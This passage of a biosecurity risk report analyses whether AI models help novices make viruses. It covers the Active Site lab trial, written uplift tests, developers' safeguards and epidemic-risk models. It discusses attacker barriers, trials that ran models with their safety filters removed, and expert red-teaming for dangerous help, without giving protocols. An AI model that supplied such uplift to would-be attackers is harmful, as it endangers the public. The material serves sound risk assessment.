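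Volunteers in a study have a working laboratory and legitimate supplies, and they don't risk arrest. Their work also ends with the laboratory task, while an attacker would still have to release the agent. Aum's attempts to produce a toxin may have failed because its equipment was not sterile, a problem that a professional laboratory would largely have prevented.

A study can also understate what some people could achieve. A three-month study misses people who would have succeeded after six months or a year, and they account for most of the novice successes in the FRI figures. Volunteers may also be less motivated than someone who has long planned an attack. Both are reasons to doubt a low success rate in the laboratory, but neither makes it easier for an attacker to keep the work secret.

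Secrecy may also make the laboratory work harder. An attacker can't openly ask colleagues for help or describe a failed experiment to a supplier. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the mere prospect of an inspection or police raid led Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum to suspend work, move equipment or destroy material. Each interruption delays the work, and in Righetti's model most people give up before they have had enough time to succeed. If working in secret halved a science graduate's chance of success in the laboratory and left the chance of operational success unchanged, about one in 800 would succeed at both stages (own arithmetic).

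## What have uplift studies found, and why are they read differently?

The estimates of laboratory success above came from surveys, expert panels and comparisons with fields such as surgery. A more direct method is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them AI and count how many in each group finish the work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest such trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI completed the main tasks slightly less often than novices without it.

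Some readers concluded that novices lack hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply, and others that 2025 models weren't good enough yet. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit, so people who expected one had little reason to change their minds.

### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

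Active Site gave the participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless and could not replicate on its own. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

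The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 82% | 78% |
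| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but one step.

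The AI group could do better on most tasks and worse on the full set because so few people finished the set. Two more successes would have raised the AI group to 7.8% and put it ahead. Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success on the two hardest core tasks had been independent, about four people across both groups would have completed both, but at least nine did (own arithmetic). This supports the view of Righetti's interviewees that novices vary greatly in talent, though differences in persistence could also explain it.

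The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would very probably have detected. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which made the trial much less likely to detect a real effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. At least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 17%, would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant (own arithmetic).

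The lack of a significant effect in this trial therefore does not rule out that AI had some effect. For the three core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core tasks, their estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI would then probably lie between 5% and 15% (own arithmetic).

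The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled results. The 1.42 figure is for one typical task, and multiplying it by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the combined effect. For three tasks, this gives 2.9, more than twice the model's own estimate for the core tasks, probably because people who succeed at one task often succeed at the next.

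The trial provides much better evidence about how often novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. The median forecaster in FRI's survey expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks. If that were the true rate, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be roughly one in a million. But that forecaster also expected 12% to succeed without AI, which implies that AI raises the success rate 2.25-fold, and the trial's confidence interval does not exclude an effect of that size (own arithmetic).

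A trial would have to be far larger to narrow the interval much. If AI really multiplies a 6.6% success rate by 1.32, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If AI doubles the rate, they would need about 250 in each group (own arithmetic). Easier tasks or a longer trial would raise the success rate in both groups and reduce the number of people needed, but the trial would then test something different.

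### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Participants with AI used it heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

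The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. People in the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet group, but weren't noticeably more likely to request the right ones.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later checked the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see how much the bad advice had mattered. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct DNA and only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them had failed at the lab work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) point out in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right DNA and the right method in their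 last attempt. The 12 successes were 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

This weakens the case that a lack of manual skill explains the result. If all 60 people who requested any materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group (own arithmetic). This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

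Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and only another trial can show whether novices would act on it successfully. Even with correct choices, more than half of the 29 failed.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar weakness in models released up to October 2025. The models could retrieve the information needed to design this kind of DNA but struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

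### Plans, questions and other tests

Laboratory trials are rare, so most of the evidence comes from written tasks. In a 2024 exercise at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams write plans for a biological attack, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and the scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Judges scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten, and the average was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

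Later models have produced larger effects in written tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with the internet group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the chance of success. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the share (own arithmetic). The institute judged feasibility with a scoring guide and checked some protocols in a laboratory, but participants did not have to carry out the protocols they wrote.

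Anthropic has run written trials with people who already have training. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction protocol with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but none of the plans was fully workable. A plan can score much higher and still fail, so the share of plans that would succeed matters more to an estimate of risk than the average score.

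Other tests have no human participants and mostly measure the quality of an AI model's answers. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts on its own troubleshooting questions. But results depend heavily on the test. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the laboratory-software company Benchling, collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments, and asked models to make suitable changes themselves. Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the available marks, and the eight other models earned between 34% and 47%.

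*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* falls between these tests and a laboratory trial, because it had novices use AI to work through biology tasks on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, so some of the models' ability was evidently lost when a novice had to ask the questions and choose among the answers. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the laboratory.

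| Study | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, working in secret |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Computer-based biology tasks | About 4 times as accurate | All laboratory work |
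| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Carrying it out |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Writing a protocol | 1.97 times the score | Carrying it out |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Up to 0.9 points more out of ten, not significant | All laboratory work |
| Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024 | Small teams | Attack plans | No significant difference | All laboratory work |

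The positive results mostly come from writing and computer tasks, and the weakest result from newer models comes from laboratory work. This pattern fits the argument that knowledge is no longer the main barrier. But the studies also differ in their models, participants and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of laboratory work.

Some smaller laboratory studies point towards a benefit. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave a bacterial genetics task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies novices with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who had only the internet, so it is unclear how much the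 LLM helped.

### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's precautions are stricter than the Active Site result alone would justify. According to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessments now focus on whether a model meets a higher threshold, CB-2, by replacing expert researchers or substantially speeding up their work. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed this threshold.

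System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. The tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 include long written virology tasks, virology questions with images and an uplift trial in creative biology. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. These tests can show that a model gives better advice than its predecessor, but they provide little direct evidence on whether someone could act on that advice in a laboratory.

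Some conclusions only compare a new model with an existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such a finding can justify using the same safeguards for the new model, but it depends entirely on the assessment of the older, stronger one. MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic run more tests with human participants, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent risk assessments.

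OpenAI has also acted on uncertain evidence. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability, although it said it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its test results since then are mixed. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. It describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and tasks on which the models still fall short.

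A company may apply safeguards as a precaution because it can no longer rule out that its model would substantially help an attacker, and because it thinks waiting for proof would be worse than being too careful. Some readers cite these decisions as evidence of high risk, but applying safeguards doesn't necessarily mean the company believes its model has made an attack likely. Companies rarely publish the kind of trial that would settle whether their models provide substantial help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

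### Different people, models and conditions

Much of the disagreement about these studies is over which people and models matter. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about biologists with doctorates, who account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. They might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because many could already do the work without help. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of AI with trained biologists. In his post for METR, Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, says such studies will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

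The age of the models matters because laboratory trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. There seem to be no results yet from a comparable trial with 2026 models. Righetti would like new trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since it took a team of four more than a year. Until there is another, anyone estimating the current risk has to combine an old laboratory result with newer results from written tests.

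Better test scores are a reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but they don't measure uplift directly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* combines several biology tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Rising scores should lead to more success in the laboratory if bad advice held the participants back, as the notebooks suggest for the DNA task, but they should make less difference if most of the difficulty lies in manual work.

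Safeguards complicate the comparison further. Active Site removed them to measure what the models could do, so its result probably overstates the help available to someone whose questions the public version would refuse. Some teams in RAND's 2024 exercise had trouble with refusals, which may have hidden part of the models' ability. How much refusals matter seems to depend on the task. Scale Labs, which helped run the computer-based study, reports that they made little difference to novices there. But when *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on specialised biological software, the leading closed models often refused. A low score can also reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower on its index than older ones because they refuse risky questions.

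Practice in using AI might also change the results. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants in that trial who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, while the UK AI Security Institute found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Active Site estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from heavier use. A link between use and success also doesn't show that using AI more would help, since more motivated people may both use AI more and succeed more often.

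Readers also differ on how much can be inferred about the whole chain from success at one step. Active Site simplified the DNA task and tested the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry one product through from beginning to end. On the other hand, an attacker might have better AI tools than the participants did. Righetti says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world, but he thinks this one suggests that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from the models' test scores.

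### What the forecasters expected

FRI's survey of 77 people shows how far the result was from expectations. Parry and colleagues asked the respondents, who did not yet know the result, what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The last column of the table divides one median forecast by the other (our calculation).

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
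| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed and were the furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because work they do routinely seems easier to them than it is for a beginner. But they expected only a modest contribution from AI, and the ratio of their medians, 1.3, is the closest of the three groups' ratios to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks. With 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

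After learning the result, most forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials but still expected some progress. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030.

The effect on the outbreak forecast was smaller, with the median falling from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

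A small fall is reasonable because the forecast covers accidents, states and trained scientists as well as novices, and the trial is relevant to only some of these. Respondents who already expected few novices to succeed also had little reason to change their forecasts. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Those 15 also show that little of the spread comes from disagreement about novices in the laboratory. They were about equally good at predicting what novices could do, but before they learned the result, their lower quartile for the risk of the outbreak was 0.01% and their upper quartile was 0.725%, more than 70 times higher.

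## How much does a measured uplift raise the estimated risk?

A laboratory trial can measure how many more novices succeed with AI, but not how much more likely an epidemic becomes. Righetti estimates the effect on epidemic risk for a hypothetical AI system that raises science graduates' laboratory success rate elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

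In Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in science graduates' success would raise the total risk less than elevenfold, because about three quarters of the baseline risk comes from people with biology doctorates, who are already fairly likely to succeed and whom he assumes to be ten times as likely to try. Most graduates who learned to make a virus would still fail operationally, and four attacks in five would still not cause an epidemic. These barriers limit the number of additional epidemics, but they reduce the factor by which risk rises only if the newly capable people are worse at overcoming them than those who could already succeed.

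### Righetti's first AI scenario

The scenario requires two trial results. In a randomised trial, AI must enable a further 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus from start to finish within three months. In a second trial, graduates with AI must write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Three-person teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND exercise.

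Righetti assumes higher laboratory success for all three groups and doubles the attempt rate of the two less skilled ones. The number of people capable of an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, also about elevenfold. Risk rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt one. Even with the doubled rates, the average among capable people falls from about 0.08 to 0.05 attempts per million people a year (own arithmetic).

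The next table shows the effect of making his changes one at a time, using central values and operational success rates of 67% for PhDs and 26% for everyone else (own arithmetic). The totals differ slightly from the published ones, which come from simulations.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
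| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% | 3.5 |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| The two less skilled groups try twice as often | 1.14% | 7.0 |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the added risk. Righetti infers the other changes, reasoning that an AI system able to teach graduates would also help PhDs somewhat, and that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved.

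The assumption about intent matters most. Without the doubled attempt rate, the risk would rise 4.2-fold. If the attempt rates of the two less skilled groups rose in proportion to their success rates, it would rise about 31-fold (own arithmetic). No trial of volunteers could show which assumption is more accurate.

Intent matters this much because it multiplies the effect of greater ability. Doubling the attempt rate would add 0.04 percentage points to the baseline risk, but 0.45 points once the laboratory rates have risen (own arithmetic). Righetti's simulations show the same effect. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

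In the scenario, AI helps with planning, but operational success stays the same. Righetti assumes that lower average ability cancels out this help, because graduates who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less able, on average, than the few who succeed without it. If the lower ability outweighed the help and operational success halved for both less skilled groups, that would offset the doubled attempt rate and bring the rise back to 4.2-fold (own arithmetic).

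A policymaker may not need to settle all of this. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario would count as "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With only the first change in the table, AI would add about 3,800 expected deaths a year, valued at $34 billion (own arithmetic), which is about a third of Righetti's estimate but still thousands of deaths.

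The multiple is also less uncertain than the risk itself. The take-off probability and the deaths per epidemic are the same before and after the uplift, so they cancel out in the ratio of the two estimates. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about the yearly risk can therefore agree that it would rise sevenfold, but they would still disagree a hundredfold about how many deaths AI adds.

### The reviewers' lower figures

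Righetti's 11 reviewers expected a slightly smaller rise. Their median estimate went from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths went from 2,000 to 8,000.

The six subject experts among them expected the risk only to triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half as steeply as Righetti's. Their median for expected deaths rose by 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. Someone who held both the risk and the death estimates would have to believe that AI makes the average epidemic about half as deadly (own arithmetic). The mismatch more likely arises because each figure is a separate median of six answers.

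### FRI's conditional forecasts

Parry and colleagues used direct judgement to make the same conversion. They asked respondents to imagine that Active Site repeated its trial in 2026 with newer models, and to forecast the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 for several possible results. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of novices with AI completed them, it rose to 1.3%.

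These three forecasts lie almost on a straight line. Each percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 points of risk, and extending the line to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2% (own arithmetic). The typical respondent therefore seems to attribute roughly two thirds of the 0.3% to causes that don't depend on novices' skill, such as accidents, states and trained scientists. The forecasts are medians, however, and few individuals may have reasoned this way.

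Most respondents thought success in the trial was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. They thought it was less closely connected to the risk of an outbreak, which is reasonable because an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill.

In the earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave almost the same figure, 1.25%, for a scenario where half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. Synthesising influenza is harder than the trial's three core tasks, so a consistent forecaster would expect success at it to indicate more risk. The figures may be similar partly because the panels and the outcomes differed, but respondents may also have reacted more to the words "half of novices" than to the task.

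Nobody has tested how accurate such conversions are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how a model's capability translates into uplift at a particular step. Its example is a cyberattack, and forecasters have far more past cyberattacks to learn from than deliberate epidemics. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes asking experts for the value of each parameter at several levels of capability, so that a new test result leads directly to a new estimate. Unlike a single forecast of the final outcome, their answers would show which parameter each expert thinks AI changes.

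### Elasticity

Elasticity, the percentage change in risk for each 1% rise in success, puts the two sources on a common scale. An elasticity of 1 means risk rises in proportion to success, and an elasticity of 0.5 means it rises half as fast. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Estimate | Rise in novice success | Rise in risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, whole scenario | 1% to 11% (+1,000%) | 0.15% to 1.05% (+600%) | 0.60 |
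| Righetti, changing only graduates' laboratory success | 1% to 11% (+1,000%) | 0.16% to 0.47% (+192%) | 0.19 |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold uplift | 5% to 25% (+400%) | 0.3% to 0.7% (+133%) | 0.33 |
| Parry and colleagues, tenfold uplift | 5% to 50% (+900%) | 0.3% to 1.3% (+333%) | 0.37 |

FRI's figures are rounded, so the true elasticity could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.50 for the fivefold uplift and from 0.29 to 0.49 for the tenfold one, both below Righetti's 0.60. Economists often calculate elasticity from logarithms when changes are this large. That would give 0.81 for his scenario and 0.53 and 0.64 for FRI's forecasts (own arithmetic), which leaves the order unchanged.

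When AI changes only one group's success, the arithmetic is simple:

Risk multiple = 1 + s × (k − 1)

Here s is the group's share of the baseline risk and k is the multiple by which its success rises. Science graduates account for about 19% of the baseline, so an elevenfold rise in their success multiplies the total risk by 1 + 0.19 × 10, or 2.9. The elasticity then equals the group's share, 0.19.

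Righetti's whole scenario has a higher elasticity because he also changes the other groups' success and the attempt rate. FRI's respondents could also allow for such effects, but they were forecasting a broader event that included accidents and attacks by states. Suppose half of FRI's 0.3% comes from causes that AI help for individuals would not affect, and the other half rises sevenfold, as in Righetti's scenario. The total would then be 1.2%, four times the baseline, for an elasticity of 0.3 (own arithmetic). The difference in scope could explain most of the gap.

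The two estimates differ much more for very large uplifts. If half of all science graduates could make the virus and Righetti's other AI assumptions stayed the same, his model would give a yearly risk of about 3.6%. If half of the 200 million other people could as well, it would give about 13%, ten times FRI's median for novices succeeding at that rate (own arithmetic). FRI's respondents may have assumed fewer attempts, stronger barriers after the laboratory stage, or a government response before 2028, but it is impossible to tell which from their single forecasts.

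Elasticity also depends on the starting point. Righetti's condition is an increase of 10 percentage points, which is an elevenfold rise from his starting estimate of 1%. His interval for graduates' current success runs from 0.1% to 4%. From 4%, the same increase would be a 3.5-fold rise, and if only the graduates' success rate changed, the total risk would rise about 2.2-fold instead of 2.9-fold. In both cases, the total risk would rise by 0.31 percentage points (own arithmetic). Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs this absolute increase, because it determines how many deaths they could prevent.

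The uplift researchers have measured is much smaller than the uplift in these scenarios. In the pooled analysis of the Active Site trial, AI multiplied success on the core tasks by an estimated 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the success of both less skilled groups in Righetti's model by 1.32 would raise the yearly risk by about 8%, and multiplying it by 2.35 would raise the risk by about 35% (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that PhDs' success and everyone's attempt rate stay the same.

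### Many novices or a few skilled people

Righetti focuses on people with little training because they have the most to gain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's panel gave somewhat capable groups a 40–50% chance of success without further help. A group that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes more generally that estimating uplift adds little when the probability was already very high.

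Biology PhDs are not yet near that limit in Righetti's model, since only 20% of them would succeed in the laboratory. If all of them could succeed, total risk would rise about fourfold, even with no change for anyone else (own arithmetic). That is more than the 2.9-fold rise from enabling a further 10% of science graduates, although science graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one.

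The comparison depends on who would try to start an epidemic. If science graduates were as likely to try as PhDs, they would account for about 70% of the baseline risk, and an elevenfold rise in their chance of success would raise the total risk eightfold (own arithmetic). A reader who thinks education has little to do with the wish to start an epidemic therefore has reason to worry much more about novices than Righetti's baseline suggests.

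A trial with novices could also miss risk that has already risen. Trained biologists are better at judging a model's answers, so they may benefit from it before novices do. If AI doubled PhDs' success in the laboratory and did nothing for the other groups, the total risk would rise by about 74% (own arithmetic), but a trial with novices would correctly find no effect on novices. Trials with experts would give earlier warning, but they are harder to run.

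The model excludes well-funded groups and states. Righetti distinguishes spreading existing skills to more people from extending what the most skilled people can do. His estimate covers mainly the first, which is one reason he calls it a lower bound. For example, an AI system could help a national laboratory achieve something new without changing the number of graduates who can make a known virus.

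An invented example shows how much a comparison of probabilities alone could leave out. Suppose ten organisations each have a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and AI raises their chance of success from 45% to 90%. If one successful attack in five causes an epidemic, the yearly risk from these organisations rises from 0.09% to 0.18%. This increase is about a tenth of the one in Righetti's scenario. But if AI also enabled them to cause epidemics that kill 25 million people instead of 2.5 million, their expected deaths would rise from 2,250 to 45,000 a year, more than three times the total in his scenario (own arithmetic).

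### Where safeguards enter the calculation

Righetti's scenario describes the risk before any new safeguards, because he wants to show what safeguards would be worth. In a decomposition model, each safeguard changes a different input. When AI models refuse requests, fewer people get help with laboratory work or planning. Screening DNA orders lowers the chance of operational success for everyone, including people who never use AI.

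If safeguards on AI models denied help to 90% of would-be attackers, leaving them with the same ability and attempt rate as without AI, the yearly risk would be 0.26% instead of 1.14%. If screening instead halved every attacker's chance of operational success, the risk would be 0.57% with AI and 0.08% without it. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add half as many percentage points as it would without screening. With both safeguards, the risk would be 0.13%, slightly below the original 0.16% baseline without AI (own arithmetic).

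In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about the combined effect of two safeguards, protecting AI models and screening, so the forecasts don't show how much of the reduction in risk respondents credited to each.

The hypothetical trial results in the later survey included no information about safeguards. A respondent who imagined 25% of novices succeeding in a 2026 trial might have expected companies and governments to react before 2028, and therefore given a lower forecast than someone who assumed no reaction. Such assumptions may explain part of the difference between FRI's elasticity and Righetti's.

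The 90% example also assumes that the people who still get help are typical of would-be attackers. But safeguards may mainly stop people who give up easily, and persistent people account for most of the expected laboratory successes. If the 10% who still get help accounted for half of the risk that AI adds, the yearly risk with safeguards only on AI models would be about 0.65%, not 0.26% (own arithmetic).

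## How do assumptions about pandemic-capable pathogens change the estimate?

The take-off probability and the number of deaths per epidemic both depend on whether the agent can spread from person to person. They have a large effect on the absolute risk, but they don't affect the sevenfold rise in risk in Righetti's first AI scenario.

### Two kinds of attack

Righetti cites a count of nine deaths worldwide from biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.18 a year. Five of the nine were from the 2001 anthrax letters. His own baseline estimate for epidemics started by lone actors is 2,000 expected deaths a year, about 11,000 times as many (own arithmetic). People could cite either the historical rate or the estimate as the risk of bioterrorism.

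To matter in his model, agents that don't spread would have to kill far more people than they have so far. Reaching 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year with over 100 deaths each, and he expects governments would strengthen their defences after the first few. For comparison, raising the yearly chance of an epidemic with 300,000 deaths by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

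Righetti makes one exception, for an agent that an attacker produces and releases on an industrial scale. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one such release over a large city could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a group with substantial resources could do this. Leaving out agents that don't spread would therefore have little effect on a risk estimate for lone actors, but probably a significant effect on one for states.

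The same choice affects what researchers test AI systems for. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tests should concentrate on harm on the scale of a pandemic, because there may be little chance of stopping it once it starts. They consider help with "bioweapons planning" too ambiguous to measure. They would instead test whether a model makes pandemic-scale harm more likely, whatever the user's intentions, and they include pandemics in animals and plants.

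Under that definition, a chatbot that improves plans for an attack with a non-spreading agent adds little to the risk, but a specialised research tool could add a lot even if none of its users intends harm. Righetti's model would leave out most of the risk from such a tool, because he counts only deliberate attacks on people.

### The take-off probability

Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a released virus goes on to cause an epidemic. He reaches this figure by multiplying three rough probabilities.

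| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Known designs can cause an epidemic | 40% |
| The attacker identifies one that can | 50% |
| It spreads after release | 80% |

The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 40%. Using 16% instead would lower the estimated baseline chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.12% a year (own arithmetic).

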